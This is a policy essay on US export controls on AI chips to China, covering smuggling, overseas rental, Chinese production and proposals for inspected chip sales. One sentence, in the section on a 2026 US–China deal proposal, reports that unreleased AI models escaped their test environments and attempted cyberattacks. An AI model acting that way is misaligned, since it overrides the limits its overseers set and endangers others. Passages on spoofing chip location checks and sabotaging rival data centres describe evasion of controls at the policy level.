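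House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. He had spent years assuring people that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. At the session he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

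In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China and would not do so. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing this. Both claims are about what people at Nvidia believed, and neither is a denial that diversion happened.

A seller's beliefs matter legally because several of the export rules apply only if the seller knows where the goods are going. American regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by choosing not to check. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has therefore asked for the letters in which Commerce may have warned Nvidia. The Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in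 case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings failed to establish.

### Estimates of the smuggled volume

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it judged that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s running at 40 percent of top speed, they could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks.

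The range is wide because the researchers had to work from press reports, resellers' advertisements and the few cases that reached a court. Court cases cover only smugglers who were caught. In December 2025, for example, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of which the accused had allegedly relabelled with the name of an invented company. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips, or roughly 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024.

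Megaspeed could change the picture a great deal. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the contracts in the Reuters records would cover

13,300,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 266,000 chips.

This figure is closer to an upper limit on smuggling than an estimate of it. The records may count some machines twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it leased them out, and many may still be running in Southeast Asia. The amount smuggled could be anything from almost none to more than the whole middle estimate for 2024. An IAEA inspector who could not account for uranium on that scale would report that the agency could draw no conclusion. American officials have no comparable accounts to check, so someone will have to go through the sales of Nvidia and its customers, data centre by data centre, as McGuire recommends.

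Buyers of smuggled chips need less skill than the Khan network's customers, who had to assemble centrifuges from parts. A smuggled AI server arrives already assembled, and the engineers who receive it have probably used the same server model before.

### Using chips without owning them

Renting computing abroad lets a Chinese developer use controlled chips without bringing them into China. The developer signs a contract with a data centre operator in, say, Malaysia, and the operator borrows against that contract to buy the chips. The developer's engineers log in from China, upload their code and training data, and start the training run. When it ends, they download the weights.

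Renting is also affordable. The run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 8,000 H100s about a year, or some 70 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour this would cost

70,000,000 × 2.50 = $175 million,

which is a modest sum for a company of Alibaba's size. In his opening statement, which Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, reproduces, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were building models this way on chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

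The nuclear industry has sold enrichment as a service for decades. A power company sends uranium to an enricher such as Urenco, pays for the separative work and gets reactor fuel back. Suppliers have generally preferred this to selling enrichment plants because they keep the dangerous equipment and can stop the service. For example, Iran had lent France a billion dollars and held a stake in a French enrichment plant, but after 1979 it never received the enriched uranium it expected.

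A chip owner can cut off a customer as easily as a uranium enricher can, but it knows less about what the customer is doing. An enricher sets the level of enrichment itself, measures the product and can refuse to go above 5 percent. A data centre operator knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but usually not what the customer is training on them. Reactor fuel also runs out after a few years, while a customer who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them for good.

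The November 2026 rule on remote access deals with volume, which an operator can measure, but it also contains an exemption that depends on purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Chinese companies can still rent large amounts of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for each user of a shop or social network. Several of the Chinese companies with the biggest recommender systems, including Alibaba, also build advanced language models. Both jobs can run on the same chips, so the operator will have to find out which one its customer is doing or take the customer's word for it. The trigger list's exemption for uranium used in alloys and ceramics raises the same difficulty.

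### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line, and SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, produces them. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses the previous generation, called immersion machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. To print the finest patterns with the longer wavelength, a factory has to split a single layer's pattern into several parts and print each in a separate pass. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factory makes fewer chips and throws more of them away.

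Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and expects the ratio to reach 17 by 2027. It says Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had then been on sale for three months, trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* puts the current ratio lower, at about four, but expects Nvidia's new chip in 2027 to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. It does not expect China to match the H100 until the last quarter of 2027. The forecasts for 2027 are based on the companies' published plans, and either company could be late.

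Comparing single chips makes China look weaker than it is, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and does about two-thirds more arithmetic than the 72-chip Nvidia rack it competed with in 2025. It also uses about four times as much power, which would make it uneconomical in many countries, but China has surplus electricity.

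Output is therefore the tighter limit, and outsiders know less about it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. A 910C does roughly 80 percent of the 16-bit arithmetic of an H100, so if Huawei kept to that plan the year's output would equal

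600,000 × 0.8 = 480,000 H100s,

or about a third of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American data centre.

Even Huawei's past chip output is a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because TSMC unknowingly made some of the silicon in Huawei's chips before the Americans found out. According to ChinaTalk, no outsider knows how much came from each company. If most of it came from TSMC, SMIC has been struggling more than Huawei's sales suggest, and Huawei will have more trouble making chips once its TSMC silicon runs out.

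China is also short of memory. *Escape Velocity*, an assessment by the consultancy Futurum, predicts that China will become independent in memory in 2027 or 2028, led by the manufacturer CXMT. Independence in lithography will probably take longer. China still imports immersion machines from ASML, and the MATCH Act would ban those sales. SMIC could keep using the machines it has, but expanding would be much harder.

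### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, combines the three leaks in one set of figures. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw licences for selling H200s to China. Each scenario has two endings, depending on how well Chinese factories do.

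| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production stays weak | US lead in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium calculates that strict enforcement would raise the 2027 US lead over China in computing power from 6 times to 12. If US computing power were the same either way, enforcement would halve what Chinese firms have, so about half of their 2027 supply would depend on things the United States could still cut off. That is a strong argument for enforcing the existing rules. Rhodium thinks closing the back doors is necessary under either policy, because Washington cannot bargain with access that Chinese companies already get without permission.

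By 2030, how strictly the controls are enforced matters less than how many chips China makes. Under strict enforcement, the American lead is either 17 times or 5 times, depending only on Chinese production. Rhodium expects a muddled outcome somewhere between the scenarios, because Washington fears retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

People disagree about how much the 2027 figure matters because they disagree about how AI will develop. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that whoever has the most computing power at that point could gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, a 12-fold lead in 2027 matters a lot even if it shrinks later. Jensen Huang and others regard AI as another step in ordinary progress, which would make 2030 and later years more important.

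### Whether controls speed up Chinese chip making

Huang's side argues that controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese AI companies have little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips if they can buy Nvidia's. Controls make them guaranteed customers for Huawei, so they pay for the next generation of Ascend chips and find the faults in Ascend's software. The Asia Society lists this among the main objections to broad restrictions, along with the damage to American companies. DeepSeek's success with limited hardware suggests that shortages can also push engineers towards more efficient methods.

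Supporters of controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Beijing made chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, seven years before the first AI chip rule, and when Washington allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Selling chips also gives Chinese developers more computing power immediately. The Cipher Brief, which sees risks in both selling and restricting chips, reports critics' warning that American companies could end up financing the Chinese AI meant to replace their own. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building up American and allied computing power as fast as possible.

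In Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in 2030 than deals do, whether Chinese production turns out weak (17 times against 5) or strong (5 times against 3). Strict enforcement loses this advantage only if it backfires by causing Chinese production to succeed. The lead in 2030 would then be 5 times, the same as with deals and weak Chinese production, though the United States would still have been further ahead in 2027.

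The controls probably do not have so large an effect. Money and customers help most with chip design and software, where China is already fairly strong. SMIC's main problem is that it cannot buy the best machines, and more orders from Alibaba do not fix that. The controls have probably increased China's efforts but also made it more difficult for them to succeed. The objection is stronger after 2030, because a Chinese company that eventually builds its own extreme ultraviolet machine would get some of its customers because of the ban on ASML's.

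### High-grade and low-grade supply

In December 1945 the Combined Development Trust's countries had 97 percent of uranium output, but the Soviet Union built its bomb with uranium from low-grade ore at home and from mines in territory its army had occupied.

Chinese chips are like low-grade ore. They need more electricity and effort to do the same work, but a government that cares enough will use them anyway. A developer would need about 10,000 of Huawei's 910C chips for a year to do the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, assuming the same 40 percent efficiency. That is under 2 percent of the planned output for 2026. The true number is higher because the software is less mature and large clusters often break down, but it would have to be many times higher before domestic production fell short.

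The concentration of chip making is still a better basis for control than the concentration of uranium was. Prospectors found new uranium within a few years because it was in the ground in many countries, whereas extreme ultraviolet machines have to be built. Occupying territory would also help less than it did with uranium. China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its advanced factories, but a captured factory would soon need spare parts and engineers from ASML and other foreign suppliers, while the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia needed mainly labour.

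Even so, a country's share of chip production is as poor a guide to what it can build as its share of uranium production was. The American lead can keep Chinese developers from training as many large models or serving as many users as their American rivals, but it cannot stop them from training a model that needs only 10,000 mediocre chips. Better algorithms make more models trainable on that many chips every year.

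## Proposals to sell AI chips under inspection

American chip controls on China rely mostly on denial, and Chinese companies respond by smuggling chips, renting them or making their own. Conditional supply would let buyers get chips lawfully if they accept inspection. A trigger-list system for chips would need a list of items, a condition of sale, an inspector, and suppliers who all apply the condition. Entry 3A090 already provides the list. But the conditions differ from buyer to buyer, no international agency inspects chips, and the supplier countries coordinate their rules without a treaty.

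The United States has come closest to conditional supply in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country overtaking the United States in computing power. The administration has since loosened its controls on the Emirates considerably, and Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return. The Zangger conditions, by contrast, are published and apply to every buyer outside the treaty. If the terms of a chip deal are unclear, other suppliers cannot match them and outsiders cannot tell whether the buyer is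 keeping its promises.

### The main designs

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an early design in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a minimum standard, and states could refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified countries. To be certified, a country might have to apply the same export controls itself, much as a buyer under the trigger list must impose the same terms on anyone it re-exports to.

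*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under its proposal, member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep chips and cloud computing from non-members. Another 2024 proposal, NPT+, would limit the most powerful AI to a few states, which would agree on rules among themselves and compensate all other states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would track their most advanced chips and follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

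*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the narrower aim, in its chapters on non-proliferation, of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors". It recommends that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly through stricter export licensing.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

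| Proposal | What it covers | Who may buy | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Chips, the inputs for making them, and possibly large-scale cloud computing | Members that regulate advanced AI | A central body and fellow members | Expulsion, with loss of hardware and software |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | High-end AI chips | Holders of a licence | Export enforcement officers | Fines, prosecution or a ban on further shipments |
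| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Chip production and all but the smallest groups of AI chips | Member states | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions first, then action to disrupt the project |

### Where the draft treaty draws its lines

The draft treaty measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each with a TPP of 15,840. Any group of chips worth more than 16 of these would have to be in a declared, monitored facility if the chips share a building, have fast connections or work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. The limit comes to

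16 × 15,840 ≈ 253,000 TPP,

which is about 47 times lower than the 12 million TPP at which the American rule on remote access applies.

Training runs would have two limits. Anyone could carry out a run of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. This upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which the 2023 executive order only required a report, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

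The limits on hardware and training are meant to work together. With 8-bit numbers and at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would need

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the lower limit, and two years to reach the upper one. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore break the first rule easily, but would find it impractical to break the second. The IAEA uses similar reasoning when it sets the frequency of inspections by how long a state would need to make a bomb.

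Better algorithms would steadily shorten those two years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, after two years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as one at today's upper limit in less than three months. To prevent this, the draft would ban research into more efficient training, faster AI chips and ways of training across scattered machines. It cites as a precedent the 1946 American law that made nuclear information secret by default.

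The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and track, but that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Models also now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, whereas in 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that running existing models did not obviously speed up AI research much. Inspectors would therefore have to watch what people were training and also what finished models were working on, which the draft describes as the more difficult job.

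A less drastic answer is to keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests changing it whenever a model reaches a given test performance with less computing than earlier models needed. In an emergency, the draft treaty's director-general could change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. That is far quicker than the Zangger Committee's procedure. But a limit that keeps falling eventually reaches ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

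### What members get and what they can lose

Non-nuclear-weapon states accepted safeguards partly because the NPT promised them peaceful nuclear energy. O'Keefe suggests several equivalents for AI, such as subsidised use of advanced models, reserved computing capacity and cash. He also warns that a country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with both. Computing time is safer to give than hardware because the supplier can stop providing it, but the recipient would then depend on the supplier. Non-aligned states complain about a similar division of rights in the nuclear trade, and Hatz lists this kind of stratification as a risk of any arrangement run by a club of advanced states.

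The draft treaty presumes approval for AI chip sales to members and denial for sales to outsiders. Outsiders would also need permission to buy any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in modern phones. These rules would put great pressure on countries to join. They would also extend the system well beyond AI, whereas the trigger list has survived partly because it does not cover ordinary industrial goods.

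Chipmaking machines would be controlled more strictly than chips. Even a member could buy them only if the United States and China agreed, because a country might join, build a factory and then withdraw. AI chips have a working life of only a few years, so an expelled country's data centres would soon fall behind. Nuclear suppliers seldom had that advantage. India, for example, could run the CIRUS reactor for decades after Canada stopped cooperating. Expulsion would be a weaker threat to a country that could make adequate chips itself, and the country would keep any models it had already trained.

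### How an inspected sale might work

Suppose a cloud company in a member country orders 1,000 H100s under the draft treaty. Monitoring starts in the factory, where each chip can be registered by serial number. Inspectors also monitor memory production, packaging and assembly so that nobody can build chips outside the system. The governments involved give at least 14 days' notice of the shipment, and the treaty's technical body must approve it before the chips leave. Inspectors may watch the transfer.

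When the chips arrive, the inspectors compare the serial numbers with the register, which each country must update at least every 90 days. A broken chip stays on the register until someone has certified its destruction. Otherwise, an owner could declare working chips defective and resell them. Measurement error might explain a shortfall in a nuclear plant, but it cannot explain one when the register lists 1,000 chips and the racks contain 997.

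Between inspections, a chip's location could be checked remotely. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that several landmarks could place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country in most cases. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret code that identifies the chip, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

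The Chip Security Act would require location checks, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments could add them to existing chips through a firmware update. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can choose not to install the update. They conclude that inspectors first have to find the chips, which limits what location checks can do about chips that smugglers have already moved.

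The draft treaty also lets inspectors check how chips are used, because knowing where chips are does not show what they are doing. The operator would declare the jobs its chips had run, and inspectors could rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips, because slow connections can be enough for running a finished model but not for training one. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

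Secret data centres are a separate problem. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find one with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Their limit of 16 is well below that, so detection would depend on sales records, informers and luck. If the system worked, a cheat could still hide many small groups of chips, but would have trouble using them together.

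### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on chips by how ready they are for use. Its ratings for five monitoring methods show how much companies could already monitor.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Misses private data centres |
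| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with willing operators | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Checks on customers' identity | Near-term | A customer can divide its work among several companies |
| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
| Meters on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

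The recognition software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, which may not be enough for inspectors. Suppose it checks 1,000 computing jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and misclassifies 5 percent of the training runs and 5 percent of the other jobs. It would correctly flag 19 training runs but also raise 49 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate all 68.

Electricity monitoring works only for large sites. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day while it was training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s draw

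16 × 0.7 = 11.2 kilowatts,

excluding cooling, which is about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

On-chip metering would be the most useful of the five, because it could count the operations a chip performs without showing an inspector the customer's data. Engineers have proposed three ways to do it. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which gradually uses up an allowance of computing. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would take up only

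400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

of an H100's transistors. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, inside a casing that resists tampering. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain, but engineers designed those for finding faults, and the chip's owner can reach them through its software.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started in January 2027, enough chips would have meters sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then China may make many more of its own chips, which would leave American suppliers less able to insist on meters. The taxonomy also finds that, of its 20 methods, the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed.

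Waiting for perfect hardware would be a mistake, though. The IAEA's seals and cameras reveal tampering but do not make cheating impossible, and the taxonomy recommends the same standard for chips. AI Frontiers has also published an argument that the United States and China could do without futuristic technology by giving auditors full access to the major AI companies. That might work for a few large, well-known companies, but it would not find secret projects.

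### Secrecy and cost

Inspection would let foreigners into buildings that hold valuable trade secrets and, in some cases, military data. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared this problem with what governments had accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing a data centre's address is a small concession by comparison.

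Inspecting what happens inside the data centre is more sensitive, because an inspector who can read a training program may learn how to copy the model, whereas one who weighs a fuel rod learns little about how to build a reactor. The draft treaty requires developers to give its technical body all the code and data for a monitored run, although inspectors could not take any away. Baker thinks that methods which reveal only whether a chip has complied could reduce these concerns to a level that governments have managed before, but the methods still have to be developed. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that owners of more complex technologies need to trust each other more before they share information about them.

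Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear inspections. The calculations assume rules that apply only to very large training projects, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of enforcing a 16-chip limit. Modifying the chips would cost extra. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies are often short of money.

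Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans, although a violation that nobody discovered would not be in the record. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, most seriously when safeguards concentrated on declared plants and missed secret ones. A chip register would have the same weakness if inspectors visited only the data centres that governments had declared.

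Each of the strong inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. Nuclear inspections first covered only research reactors, and the Americans and Soviets tried inspections on medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. A register of exported chips with spot checks would be a reasonable start. It would require no new hardware, and would have made it much easier to determine how many chips went to Megaspeed.

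### Who would have to agree

The United States and the Soviet Union both sent the letters that put the trigger list into effect in 1974. They were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the list placed little burden on them because it restricted third states. The American chip rules are aimed mainly at the country's chief rival, which makes them closer to CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc. But CoCom's members decided together, whereas the United States writes the chip rules alone and then asks the Netherlands, Japan and others to help.

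O'Keefe accepts the comparison and says that Chips for Peace could begin as a modern CoCom, a group of the democracies that control the supply chain. It could set conditions for buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia as long as nobody else sold comparable chips. If Huawei begins exporting in quantity without asking for inspections, buyers who dislike the conditions will buy from Huawei instead. China would then have to join the suppliers that apply the rules. O'Keefe leaves open whether it could, while Scher and colleagues give China and the United States a veto each.

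In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues consider such an agreement unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. They argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons, conditions that have no accepted equivalent in AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that the vulnerability already exists. A state that feared a rival's AI project could spy on it, corrupt the training run, cut the power or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could still get in. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It predicts that governments will accept inspection to avoid being attacked by mistake.

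The threat of sabotage is real but harder to judge than the nuclear threat. Both superpowers could count missiles and knew roughly what a missile would do to a city, but nobody knows how far a rival's AI would have to advance before a government attacked it, or whether the attack would work. Sabotage can also destroy the cooperation it is meant to encourage, as when Iran shut out inspectors after the 2025 strikes.

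The trigger list did not need the superpowers to limit themselves, so a first agreement on chips might not either. The United States and China could both require inspection before selling large numbers of AI chips to anyone else. NPT+ relies on this reasoning. A tenth nuclear state changes the balance between the great powers much less than the first did, so the great powers risk less if someone cheats. But China has little reason to help police American chip exports while it is the main target of the controls. It would probably want its own access to chips settled at the same time.

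In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using China's access to AI chips as leverage. The article followed calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow development of the most advanced AI, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should threaten to restrict China's chip supply and offer to relent in exchange for limits on both countries. The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan supports their claim that China would refuse a deal that kept it in second place.

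Selling chips under inspection is a better use of export controls than withholding them indefinitely, but it works only if China needs what the United States withholds. American leverage is probably greatest in the next year or two. Rhodium Group expects the American lead in 2030 to depend heavily on how many chips China makes. Every smuggled or rented chip already weakens the threat to withhold them. Washington has also been giving its leverage away, since none of the conditions in its January 2026 rule on H200s concerns the pace of AI development.

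The United States would also have to keep its commitments. The 1994 deal with North Korea collapsed after work on the promised reactors ran late and Washington accused North Korea of cheating. A chip deal could fail similarly if a later president or Congress stopped the sales, or if either side secretly began using much better algorithms. China might also use American chips as a stopgap while it continued building its own industry.

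A set of papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for advanced AI and proposes an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Because the same chips serve both, the cartel would still need a way to inspect how members used them.

Kahn and Horowitz would prefer to focus on standards for particular sectors. Their AI Frontiers essay points out that agencies already oversee medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and could update their rules for AI without waiting for a treaty between rivals. They also argue that if free models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips. Chip inspections would then detect less of the AI use that matters. That seems right for everyday uses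 of AI, but a model good enough for most armies may still be no substitute for the best one in a crisis.

Export conditions can also back up standards. Trager and colleagues modelled their certificates partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the bodies that Kahn and Horowitz recommend. Countries already refuse landing rights to airlines that don't meet their safety rules, and the lost business persuades the airlines' home governments to improve their inspections. The United States could similarly make access to its chips depend on a government's AI rules, starting with something as simple as a register of large data centres. This would work for countries that buy most of their chips abroad, but it would have much less effect on China.
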